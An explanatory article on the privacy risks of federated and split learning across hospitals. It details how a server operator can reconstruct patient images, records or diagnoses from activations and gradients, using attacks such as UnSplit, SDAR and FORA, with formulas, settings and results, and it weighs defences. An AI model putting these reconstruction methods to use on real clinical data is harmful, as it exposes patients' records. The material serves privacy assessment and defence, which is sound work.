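# Privacy risks of training one neural network across several healthcare providers without sharing patient records

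## How hospitals train one network together, and what reaches the central server

Federated learning and split learning are two methods for training one neural network on records that several organisations hold, without the organisations sharing those records. They are useful to hospitals because a single hospital rarely sees enough patients, or a varied enough mix of them, to train a model that works well elsewhere, and privacy rules such as HIPAA, the US health-records law, make it hard to pool records in one place. Under either method, a central server coordinates the training while the records stay on each hospital's own computers. Those computers send the server numbers calculated from the records, and the privacy risk depends on how much of a patient's record someone could reconstruct from those numbers.

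How much the server's operator knows about the data it receives depends partly on who the operator is. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) describes a case it calls realistic, in which a researcher controls the model's design and runs the server, and healthcare providers are the clients, which hold the data and compute on it locally. For example, a university team might want to detect eye disease from retinal photographs at five clinics. The team decides how many layers the network has and which of them each clinic will run, writes the software, and receives everything the clinics' computers send. A cloud company that only rented out the machine would know far less about the numbers arriving on it.

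### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The results, called the layer's activations, become the next layer's input. In a diagnostic network, the first layer takes in the pixels of a scan or the fields of a health record, and the last layer outputs a score for each possible diagnosis.

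Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number for how far the network's output is from the label, which here is the diagnosis a doctor recorded. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η·g, where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the step size. It calculates the gradient by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backwards, using at each layer only that layer's own numbers and the gradient from the layer after it. The computer repeats these steps many times, using a small batch of records each time.

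In split learning, one computer runs a network's early layers and another runs the late ones. Because backpropagation goes layer by layer, the two need to exchange only activations on the forward pass and a gradient on the backward pass. Federated learning instead gives every client a copy of the whole network.

### A round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google, with mobile phones in mind. One round goes like this:

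1. The server sends each client the current weights of the whole network.
2. Each client trains that copy on its own records, either for a single step or for several passes through the data.
3. Each client sends back its update, which is either the gradient or the changed weights.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more influence to clients with more records (w = Σ (nₖ/n)·wₖ, where client k holds nₖ of the n records), and starts the next round with the result.

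A client that sends weights instead of gradients can still reveal its gradient. The server knows the weights it sent out, so if the client took one step, the server can subtract one set of weights from the other and divide by the learning rate η to get the gradient exactly. After several local steps, the difference combines gradients from successive versions of the network, which makes it harder to work with, but those gradients still come only from that client's records.

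McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that clients must still place some trust in the server. They gave the example of a text model whose input is just a list of which words occur, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Similarly, if a clinic's model takes a list of diagnosis codes as input, a non-zero gradient entry for a code means that at least one patient in the batch has it. McMahan's team expected that extracting data from a dense image network's updates would be harder but still possible, and later attacks did reconstruct images from updates.

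Hospitals also lose some of the privacy protection that phones get from random selection. When phones train a network together, the server picks a random fraction of a very large group each round. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, point out that biomedical consortia have few members and that all of them must contribute to every update. So unless the hospitals add further protection, the server receives an update from every hospital in every round and can link each update to the hospital that sent it.

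### A round of split learning

Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, set out the original algorithm at MIT. In the simplest version, usually called vanilla split learning, a round has these steps:

1. A clinic runs a batch of records through the first few layers and stops at the cut layer.
2. It sends the cut-layer activations to the server, together with the labels.
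3. The server runs the activations through the remaining layers, calculates the loss, backpropagates as far as the cut layer and adjusts its own weights.
4. It sends the clinic the gradient at the cut layer and nothing more.
5. The clinic finishes the backpropagation through its own layers and adjusts their weights.

In split learning, the server receives a separate list of activations for each record, along with that record's diagnosis, and receives a new list each time training returns to that record. A federated update instead combines what a client learned from a batch or its whole dataset. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models*, tried to compare the two methods by counting how many numbers each reveals per record. For federated learning, this is the number of weights in the network divided by the number of records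 at the site. For split learning, it is the width of the cut layer, however many records there are. With 23 million weights and a cut layer of 512 numbers, federated learning would reveal fewer numbers per record only at sites with more than 44,000 records, so split learning does better at small clinics by this measure.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the count is not a rigorous measure of privacy. The literature calls cut-layer activations "smashed data", but they can contain more numbers than the original input. In *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026), the first layers of a standard image network turn a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, into 4,096 activations, which the clinic then sends. Cutting deeper usually produces a more compact message that retains less of the original input, but it requires more computing by the clinic. Attacks that recover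 records from activations are also harder at deeper cuts.

What the server's owner knows in advance depends on who designed the clinic's layers. Gupta and Raskar require the server's owner to control the architecture, and in their algorithm the server sends the first client a description of the layers to run. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) instead assumes that the clients agree on the design among themselves and keep their part of it hidden from the server. The researcher's case follows Gupta and Raskar, so an attack that "assumes knowledge of the client architecture" needs no extra assumption if the attacker is the server's owner, who already has that knowledge.

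In the original algorithm, clinics take turns training. Before its turn, each clinic fetches the latest client-side weights from the clinic that trained last, either directly or as an encrypted file that passes through the server or a third party. Encryption matters because a server that could read those weights could run any guessed image through the clinic's layers and check whether the activations matched those the clinic sent.

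Gupta and Raskar also argued that the server could not find the weights by itself, but their reasoning doesn't support that conclusion. Reordering the N outputs of a fully connected layer doesn't change what the network computes, so at least N! settings of the weights are equivalent. With 4,096 outputs, a server that tested one ordering per second would need longer than the age of the universe to try them all. This arithmetic is right, but an attacker doesn't need to find the clinic's particular setting, because all of them compute the same function.

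### U-shaped, vertical and splitfed variants

Vanilla split learning gives the server the diagnosis used as the training label, which for many patients is the most sensitive item in the record. The U-shaped variant avoids this by keeping the first and last layers at the clinic and only the middle layers on the server. The clinic sends activations to the server, which processes them and returns its output. The clinic then finishes the prediction and uses the label to calculate the loss. The gradient passes back from the clinic's last layers through the server's middle layers to the clinic's first layers. The server never receives a label, but it does receive a gradient that the clinic calculated using the label, and that gradient can leak information about the label.

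Vertical partitioning is for institutions that hold different kinds of data about the same patients. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, gave the example of a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory. Each runs its own first layers on its own data. The two sets of activations are joined end to end, and the server trains the remaining layers on the combined list, using the labels. It then sends each institution the part of the gradient for its own activations. The activations must be matched patient by patient, so the institutions need a shared ordering or identifier, and the server ends up with linked information from both about each person. Malpetti and colleagues report that the horizontal layout, with the same kind of data about different patients, is by far the more common in bioinformatics.

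Because taking turns is slow, *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) has all the clinics work at once. Each clinic sends its activations and labels to a main server, which Thapa and colleagues say could be a cloud machine or "a researcher with high-performance computing resources". The main server returns a cut-layer gradient to each clinic and averages the resulting changes to its own layers. Each clinic then updates its layers and sends their weights to a second machine, the fed server, which averages them as in federated learning and sends the average back.

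The second server is there to protect privacy, since Pasquini and colleagues note that a single server doing both jobs would hold both halves of the network. Li and colleagues add that the fed server must be a trustworthy third party that does not collude with the main server. A research team short of staff might well be tempted to run both, but it would then have the activations, the labels and the weights of the layers that produced the activations. Thapa and colleagues suggest that clinics could use a single server if they encrypted their weights so that the server could average them without reading them.

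The table lists the messages for a researcher who designed the network and runs the server, before anyone adds encryption or noise.

| Arrangement | What the server receives | What it sends back | What it already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | Each clinic's gradient or changed weights | The averaged weights of the whole network | Architecture, all weights it sent out, each clinic's number of records |
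| Vanilla split | Activations and label for each record | Gradient at the cut layer | Architecture, its own weights |
| U-shaped split | Activations for each record; gradient at the end of its own layers | Its output for each record; gradient at the cut layer | Architecture, its own weights |
| Vertical split | Activations from each institution for the same patients; labels | Each institution's share of the gradient | Architecture, its own weights, which rows belong together |
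| Splitfed, main server | Activations and labels from all clinics at once | Gradient at the cut layer, to each clinic | Architecture, its own weights |
| Splitfed, fed server | Weights of each clinic's layers | The average of those weights | The previous average |

### What split learning promised hospitals

In 2018, Vepakomma and colleagues proposed split learning for health care using a method called SplitNN, which they wrote "does not share raw data or model details with collaborating institutions". They said it would get around the obstacles of HIPAA, lack of trust and limited patient consent, and recommended its U-shaped version when labels include sensitive information such as disease status.

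The paper's evidence for split learning covered computing and bandwidth. Training on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, with 100 clients took 0.1548 trillion arithmetic operations per client, roughly 190 times less than the 29.4 trillion for federated learning. In another test with 100 clients, each client exchanged 6 gigabytes under split learning and 3 under federated learning. Split learning used less bandwidth only at 500 clients, with 1.2 gigabytes against 2.4, and few hospital consortia have even 100 members. The paper contains no test of what a server could recover from the activations, so its privacy claim rested on the records themselves never being sent.

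The original figures for computing savings are dated, and later medical tests gave mixed results. Li and colleagues, using five simulated clients, found that split learning reduced the weights held at the client by about 99% and the computation by 77% on medical images. On two tasks using electronic health records, it saved less than 4% of the weights because nearly all of the network sat on the client's side of the split. They also repeated the privacy claim, reasoning that a server without the client's layers would find them hard to invert, but did not test it. Erdoğan and colleagues had tested it in 2022 and concluded that split learning without further protection gives "no more than a false sense of security".

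*Explainable Split-Learning-Based Framework for Accurate Pulmonary Nodule Classification*, a recent study of lung nodules, still counts it as a privacy gain that clients send only intermediate features. Other work has become more careful. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) also keeps the early layers at the hospitals and the prediction layers on a coordinating server, but it treats leakage at the boundary between them as something to audit and trade off against accuracy.

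### Who might attack

Security researchers distinguish between honest-but-curious and malicious servers. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Clinics cannot detect this, because the traffic looks the same whether or not someone analyses it afterwards. A malicious server departs from the protocol. In the attack of Pasquini and colleagues, it sends back gradients computed for the attacker's objective instead of the agreed medical task. The clinic's software applies whatever gradient arrives, so the server can steer the clinic's layers towards producing activations it can invert.

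The line between an honest and a dishonest server is less clear when the server's owner also designed the network. Before training begins, a researcher may choose to cut the network after very few layers, perhaps only to reduce the load on the clinics' computers, which makes the activations easier to invert. If the server then follows the protocol, it is honest by the standard definition. Clinics that consider only how the server will behave during training overlook the privacy effects of these earlier design decisions.

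Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious client can also attack, recovering typical examples of another client's private data. A clinic could also weaken the protection of all the others by passing its copy of the layers to the server, because the clinics' layers share the same weights or regularly synchronise them.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Attack papers usually work with images and report how close the attacker's reconstruction came to the original. The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference between the two images at each pixel, averaged over all pixels. Identical images have an MSE of zero. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale, where higher means closer. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10·log₁₀(MSE), so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30.

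The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern. *PRECODE* (2021), a paper on defending against gradient attacks, gives the formula, which for an original x and a reconstruction r is:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵣ + c₁)(2σₓᵣ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵣ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵣ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average pixel value, σ² is the variance, σₓᵣ is the covariance of the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. SSIM ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the images are identical.

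None of these scores measures privacy directly. Cihangiroglu and colleagues warn that matching background pixels distort the score when a black background fills most of a picture, and they report versions that count only the foreground. Many medical scans also have wide black borders, so a nearly black guess could score fairly well while showing nothing of the patient.

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, compared the scores with human judgement. Five annotators judged whether they could recognise what each reconstruction showed, across five sets of photographs and four attacks. In one test, the team ranked 14 networks by how much they leaked, using the annotators' judgements and then each score. They measured how closely each score's ranking matched the annotators', with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. SSIM reached 0.29,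 and the best score they tried, which compares whole sets of images instead of pairs, reached 0.56. They also show two reconstructions of the same photograph where people could not recognise the one that did better on MSE, PSNR and SSIM.

So a reader of these papers should look at the reconstructed images as well as the scores. Even that may not be enough for medical images, because a layperson can't tell whether a blurred retina is recognisable, and the main concern is whether someone could match it to a patient or diagnose a disease from it. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement in the field on how to measure reconstruction quality. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends pairing any similarity score for images with a test of whether people can be re-identified or how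 accurately the attacker infers a sensitive attribute.

Attacks on health records in table form can't be judged by looking at a reconstructed picture, and an average error can mislead badly. An attacker might get blood pressure, weight and forty laboratory values slightly wrong and HIV status exactly right, and the average error would not show which field was exact. The 2026 paper therefore recommends reporting results for each field and comparing them with what the attacker could have guessed anyway. If 95% of a clinic's patients do not have a condition, an attacker who answers "no" for everyone is right 95% of the time without seeing any messages.

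## Reconstructing patient records from the activations clinics send

Suppose a patient's record consists of two numbers, a and b, and the clinic's layers compute 2a + b and a − b. For one patient, the clinic sends the server (7, 2). If the server has the weights, it can recover the record by adding the two equations to get 3a = 9, so a = 3 and b = 1. If it doesn't have the weights, any record except (0, 0) could have produced (7, 2) under some set of weights. For example, layers that computed a + 2b and b − a would have produced it from the record (1, 3).

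Watching more rounds of training doesn't necessarily help the server reconstruct records. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues proved this for a client that runs one purely linear layer in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024). If the client rotates or reflects its records (for example, by swapping features a and b) and changes its starting weights to match, it sends exactly the same activations at every step of ordinary gradient descent, so the server can't tell the two cases apart from the messages alone.

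An attacker needs some outside knowledge to reconstruct a record from its activations. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) defines the attacker's general problem as a search for the record x that minimises L(f(x), z) + λ·R(x), where f is the clinic's layers and z is the activations it sent. L measures how far f(x) is from z, R penalises guesses that don't look like real records, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. An honest-but-curious server normally lacks f, so most of the effort in an attack goes into finding a substitute for f.

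Sometimes the server has f. A researcher who runs both servers in splitfed has the clinics' weights, and one who supplied the starting weights knows them for the first batch. Erdoğan and colleagues compared their own attack, UnSplit, which has to estimate the client's weights, with an older attack that uses the true weights. The older attack produced images closer to the originals.

### UnSplit: guessing the record and the weights by turns

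UnSplit (2022) is for a server that knows the architecture of the clinic's layers but has neither their weights nor any similar data. It works like this:

1. The server builds a copy of the clinic's layers with random weights, and starts with a blank guess at the image.
2. It keeps the copy's weights fixed and adjusts the guessed image to bring the copy's output closer to the activations the clinic sent.
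3. It keeps the image fixed and adjusts the copy's weights towards the same goal.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

If z is what the clinic sent, f̃ is the copy, θ̃ its weights and x̃ the guessed image, the two steps are:

x̃ ← the image that minimises MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), z) + λ·TV(x̃)

θ̃ ← the weights that minimise MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), z)

TV stands for total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

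TV(x) = Σ √((xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²)

Minimising it favours smooth images, and the attack uses no other prior knowledge about images. Updating the image and the weights in a single step often gave poor results, so Erdoğan and colleagues alternated between them. They set λ to 0.1 for the three shallowest cuts and to 1 for deeper ones.

The UnSplit experiments used 50 images from each of three benchmark sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the average mean squared error (MSE) for attacks on a trained client.

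| Layers at the client | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.084 | about 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.197 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.089 |

UnSplit's errors are large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who guessed the same uniform grey for every picture would get a mean squared error (MSE) of roughly 0.09 on MNIST, 0.12 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10. UnSplit's error is lower than this on all three datasets when the client holds one layer, and on MNIST when it holds up to three. With more client layers, the errors give little sign of recovery, although MSE is a crude measure and Erdoğan and colleagues described images they recovered from a three-layer client as high quality.

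UnSplit did less well in later tests. Semenov and colleagues ran the published code and recovered good images when the client had one layer, but badly degraded ones at deeper cuts. They also tested a client with a single fully connected layer. On MNIST, the copy's output matched the true activations almost perfectly, with an error of 3 × 10⁻⁸, but the recovered images had an error of 0.27. As in the two-number example, the attack had found a different combination of image and weights that gave the same activations.

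The attack needs only a personal computer, on which Erdoğan and colleagues inverted each image in one to five minutes. At that rate, one machine would need 17 to 83 hours for 1,000 records, and the server could store the activations and invert them after training ends. Adding clinics doesn't protect any of them, because they take turns with the server and all update the same client-side weights. The attack also works, slightly less well, on a client whose weights are still random, so the leak starts with the first batch.

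### SDAR: training a stand-in for the clinic's layers

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes attacks like UnSplit, which search for each record individually, from attacks that learn a general way to turn activations back into records. The second kind needs auxiliary data. The researcher running the server would probably have some, because public collections exist for many kinds of medical image and the clinics must say what kind of data they hold before anyone can design the network.

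In the basic version, the server trains a simulator, a network meant to behave like the clinic's layers. It connects the simulator to its own layers and trains the combination to classify the auxiliary records, but updates only the simulator so that the joint training goes on as agreed. It also trains a decoder to turn the simulator's activations back into the auxiliary records, which is easy because the server has both. Finally, it applies the decoder to the clinic's activations.

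In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that the simulator learned to classify the auxiliary images about as well as the real network classified the client's. But its activations didn't look like the client's, so a decoder that worked on the simulator's activations failed on the real ones.

Their attack, SDAR, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, adds two discriminators. A discriminator is a network that learns to tell two kinds of input apart, while another network learns to fool it. The first discriminator compares the simulator's activations with the client's, which pushes the simulator to produce activations of the same kind. The second compares images decoded from the client's activations with real auxiliary images, which pushes the decoder towards realistic pictures. With S for the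 simulator, R for the decoder, g for the server's layers, D₁ and D₂ for the discriminators, x′ and y′ for an auxiliary image and its label, and z for the client's activations, the attacker minimises:

loss(S) = classification loss of g(S(x′)) against y′ + λ₁·BCE(D₁(S(x′)), 1)

loss(R) = MSE(x′, R(S(x′))) + λ₂·BCE(D₂(R(z)), 1)

BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is small when the discriminator outputs 1, meaning "real". Zhu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.02 and λ₂ to 0.00001, so the discriminators affect training only slightly. In vanilla split learning, the server also gives the clinic's labels to the decoder and both discriminators.

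They tested it on ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image network, and cut it after four to seven of its nine building blocks. At split level 7, the client runs 15 of the 20 layers and holds nearly half the weights. They also ran UnSplit and PCAT, an attack that Xinben Gao and Lan Zhang published in 2023. PCAT resembles the basic version described above, but it matches the labels of the auxiliary images to those in the client's batch and starts only after the noisy early stage of training. The table gives the average MSE on CIFAR-10 in vanilla split learning.

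| Split level | Layers at the client | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0667 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0673 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0679 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |

UnSplit did no better than a grey square at any level. At level 7, PCAT's error was only a little lower than a grey square's, and SDAR's was 63% lower than PCAT's. SDAR's images were only slightly worse than those from the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which a malicious server sends the client false gradients. Zhu and colleagues had to write their own version of PCAT because its code was not public, which may have disadvantaged it somewhat. The example reconstructions they print are the best of five runs.

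SDAR depends mostly on the first discriminator. Removing it raised the error at level 7 from 0.0212 to 0.0579, while removing the second raised it only to 0.0234. Withholding the labels from the decoder and the discriminators raised it to 0.0229, which suggests that a U-shaped arrangement protects the images very little. In a direct test of that arrangement, SDAR's error was still only 0.0247, even though the server also had to simulate the client's last layers.

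SDAR also needs little compute. Training and attack together took about 0.17 seconds per batch on half of one data-centre graphics processor, about 0.04 seconds more than with PCAT. UnSplit needed more than an hour for a batch of 128 images on the same hardware.

### How much the attacker must know

Zhu and colleagues also gave SDAR less auxiliary data. With 5% as many images as the client had, the error at level 7 rose from 0.0212 to 0.0297. Removing ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from the auxiliary set raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. Similarly, the attack would probably do worse on a clinic's patients if their disease didn't appear in the attacker's public images.

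A server that knew only the input and output sizes of the client's network, not its architecture, still reached an error of 0.0258 at level 7. The test was fairly easy for the server, though, because its simulator was the client's own network without the skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The auxiliary images also came from the same dataset as the client's. An attacker with scans from a different hospital's machine would find reconstruction harder.

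*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) introduced FORA, an attack that uses neither labels nor the server's layers and assumes no knowledge of the client's design. The server builds a substitute client from generic layers and trains it only to make its activations on auxiliary images resemble the client's, using a discriminator and a statistical distance between the two sets of activations. Once the joint training ends, the server trains a network to invert the substitute and applies it to the last activations it received from the client.

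The auxiliary data came from different collections than the images under attack, with 5,000 pictures from CINIC-10 used to attack CIFAR-10 and 10,000 portraits from FFHQ used to attack CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. On CIFAR-10, FORA reached an SSIM of 0.926 at the shallowest cut, then 0.830, 0.622 and 0.030 at the next three. PCAT scored 0.853, 0.642, 0.291 and 0.121 at the same cuts, even though the test gave it 5% of the client's private images. FORA did better at the first three cuts, and both attacks largely failed at the fourth.

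The source of the auxiliary images mattered much more for faces than for objects. FORA's SSIM at the second cut was 0.777 with auxiliary portraits from CelebA itself, but 0.476 with portraits from FFHQ. On CIFAR-10, changing the source made almost no difference. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that face images are sensitive to differences in sampling and alignment. Medical scans are probably more like faces, since every image in a set shows the same body part and the scanner's settings account for much of the variation. A researcher with pilot data from one of the participating clinics would be in a much stronger position than one with only public images.

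### Attacks since 2025, and a test on medical images

Researchers still test new defences against these attacks. Cihangiroglu and colleagues (May 2026) tested theirs against SDAR, UnSplit and FORA, and called server-side reconstruction a critical risk. *Guarding the Middle* (2026) assumes much the same attacker as SDAR, an honest-but-curious server that knows the design of the client's layers and has data with similar features. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* lists other attacks, including an improved PCAT and MAERA, which runs after training has converged. Both attacks learn to invert the activations.

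*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) uses an image generator to reconstruct inputs to a trained network that remains split between a client and a cloud server. This would apply to clinics that keep using the network for diagnosis after the study ends, because they would send each new patient's activations to the server. Zhu and colleagues consider a trained network easier to attack because the client's weights no longer change.

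Few of these tests use medical images. *DiffusedSplitFed* (Shiranthika and Saeedi, 2026) reports one that does, on a splitfed network that outlines structures in an image. The test used five simulated clients and three kinds of image, resized to 240 by 240 pixels. Without a defence, the attacker's reconstructions scored as follows.

| Images | SSIM | PSNR (decibels) | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.845 | 20.8 | 0.0105 |
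| Five-day-old human embryos | 0.762 | 20.2 | 0.0128 |
| Ultrasound during labour | 0.754 | 17.5 | 0.0223 |

The skin-lesion score is close to FORA's at the second cut on CIFAR-10, though the skin-lesion images have more than 50 times as many pixels. But Shiranthika and Saeedi trained the attacker on activations from the first round paired with the original images, which a real server would not normally have. The test therefore shows that the activations contain enough detail to rebuild much of the picture, but it is weaker evidence of whether a server could learn to do so without seeing any patient images.

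A researcher who runs the fed server could approximate such pairs. In this splitfed design, that server sends the clients their weights, so the researcher could put public skin photographs through the same layers and record the activations. These would match a clinic's activations less closely as the clinic trained, until the researcher received the updated weights in the next round.

Shiranthika and Saeedi also tested a defence that disturbs the activations with noise and then passes them through a denoising network at the client. The strongest versions lowered SSIM to 0.69 for skin lesions, 0.54 for embryos and 0.68 for ultrasound. They did not test an attacker who knows the denoising network's weights, which a researcher running the fed server would also receive.

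### Deeper cuts, narrower layers and smaller messages

Cutting the network at a deeper layer weakened both the SDAR and FORA attacks. SDAR's reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 was two and a half times as high at level 7 as at level 4, and FORA failed at its fourth cut. But moving the cut from level 4 to level 7 also increased the number of weights the client holds from about 29,000 to about 125,000, out of 274,000.

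Clinics also cannot assume that any cut depth is safe. Zhu and colleagues moved the cut to level 9, leaving the server only 650 weights, and SDAR's error was still falling when training stopped. Erdoğan and colleagues had similarly concluded that having clinics compute more layers increases security against their own attack but does not guarantee it.

Narrower layers also make images harder to reconstruct. The width of an image layer is its number of filters, and each filter adds a whole grid of numbers to what the client sends. Zhu and colleagues doubled and halved the filters in their networks and found that the attack generally did better on the wider ones. Wider activations carry more information about the image, and this outweighs the extra complexity, which many people had expected to make wider networks harder to copy and so harder to attack. Earlier attack papers had often used unusually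 wide networks with shallow cuts, in one case up to 512 filters for 32-by-32-pixel images, which made the attacks look stronger than they would be on standard designs.

SDAR also reconstructed data less accurately when the network had no skip connections. At level 7, its error was 0.0350 on PlainNet-20, which is otherwise like ResNet-20, compared with 0.0212 on ResNet-20. The researcher normally chooses all of these features, so clinics that want a design that leaks less would have to ask for it before training starts.

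Clinics can shrink the activations they send instead of redesigning the layers. Cihangiroglu and colleagues multiply the activations by a fixed random matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into as few as 128. They report that this cut the attacks' reconstruction ability by up to seven times and kept 97.3% of the original accuracy.

Sending fewer numbers does not guarantee privacy either, because the server knows the matrix and an attacker with a good model of typical images can sometimes recover a picture from far fewer numbers than it has pixels. Cihangiroglu and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that makes the activations of all records with the same label more similar. In a hospital, this would make individual patients harder to tell apart but would also separate them more clearly by diagnosis.

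### Whether fully connected layers are enough

Semenov and colleagues argue that when institutions hold different data about the same patients, putting a fully connected layer on the client's side can stop reconstruction. If the input to such a layer is rotated, another set of weights always produces the same activations, so many inputs fit what the server receives equally well. The image layers in most attack papers apply the same small filter at every position, so nearly all of the possible connections stay at zero, and a rotated version of their weights is usually not a valid image layer. Fewer combinations of image and weights therefore fit the activations, which gives the attacker a better chance of finding the right one.

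In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, UnSplit and the malicious-server attack of Pasquini and colleagues recovered images from clients with image layers but failed when the client had fully connected layers. Using fully connected layers reduced accuracy slightly on MNIST (from 98.7% to 98.4%) and Fashion-MNIST (from 89.2% to 88.3%), and more on CIFAR-10 (from 93.6% to 89.3%).

Semenov and colleagues proved that if a client with one linear layer multiplies its records by a secret, fixed rotation before that layer, even a malicious server that knows the starting weights can recover the records only in rotated form. This suits the vertical setting, where each institution has its own layers and doesn't need to share weights with the others. Clinics in the horizontal setting share one set of client-side weights, so they could do this only if they all agreed on the same secret rotation.

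However, the proofs only cover a server that has no information about what the records look like. Auxiliary data would provide that information, since real records follow patterns that rotated ones would break. The attack of Pasquini and colleagues failed even with auxiliary data, but Semenov and colleagues did not test the SDAR or FORA attacks. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a review of attacks on split learning, describes newer work that adapts reconstruction to vertically partitioned data. Fully connected layers are worth using where they reduce accuracy only slightly, but the evidence doesn't support using them as the only protection.

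### From benchmark pictures to scans, tables and clinical notes

SDAR's error was higher on larger pictures. With the same network at level 7, it was 0.0212 on CIFAR-10, 0.0300 on photographs of 64 by 64 pixels and 0.0340 on photographs of 96 by 96. The photographs came from different collections, so size may not be the only cause. Medical scans are often many times larger than these photographs.

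Differences between clinics' data also weakened the attack slightly. When Zhu and colleagues gave ten clients different classes of picture, the error on the 64-pixel photographs rose from 0.0300 to 0.0419. They point out that the server knows which client sent each batch, so it could collect suitable auxiliary data for each one.

A more basic problem is that scans of the same body part look alike. A decoder trained on thousands of chest X-rays can produce a convincing one from very little information, and it would score well on SSIM because the ribs, heart and lungs are roughly in the right place. It might still miss a small nodule, or add one that the patient doesn't have. Shiranthika and Saeedi's scores show that the activations preserve overall structure, but not whether they preserve small findings.

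How much of a tabular record the server can reconstruct depends largely on whether it knows the weights. Suppose a record has 40 fields and the clinic's first layer turns them into 128 activations. The layer's fixed function often keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so if the server knows the weights, each non-zero activation gives it one equation. If 40 of those equations are independent, the server can solve for every field exactly, as in the two-number example.

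If the server doesn't know the weights, tables should be harder to attack than images, because networks for tables usually start with fully connected layers, which can produce the same activations from a rotated record if their weights are rotated to match. But tables have strict formats, and with enough patients the server could use these to rule out many of the wrong answers. For example, if a field for sex must be 0 or 1, a rotated record that gives 0.6 can't be right. The papers that introduced UnSplit, SDAR and FORA tested these attacks only on images, so there is little direct evidence on how well they would work on tables.

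The risk is greater for clinical notes. Semenov and colleagues warn that their argument may not hold for language models, whose inputs are words from a fixed list instead of continuous numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack called EIA, which either trains a network to invert the activations or searches for words whose activations match the ones the client sent. It also notes that fine-tuning changes a language model's weights so little that a server can use its own copy of the original model to predict the client's labels accurately. That copy would presumably also help the server recover the text. When clinics fine-tune a public model on their notes, the server therefore comes close to knowing the weights.

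## Inferring diagnoses from gradients and activations

In vanilla split learning and splitfed, clinics send each patient's diagnosis to the server as the training label, so the server can read it without an attack. Federated learning and U-shaped split learning keep labels at the clinic, but the server can often infer them from the gradients and activations it receives.

### The sign rule in federated learning

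The last layer of a diagnostic network gives each possible diagnosis a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, set out how the gradient of this loss depends on the label:

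∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of diagnosis i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for all others. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient is negative for the correct diagnosis and positive for every other one.

The last layer also adds a constant, called a bias, to each diagnosis's score, and the bias has the same gradient as the score. Suppose the network gives a patient probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three diagnoses and the patient has the second. The bias gradients are then (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and only the entry for the patient's diagnosis is negative. The server can therefore identify the diagnosis even though the network predicted the wrong one.

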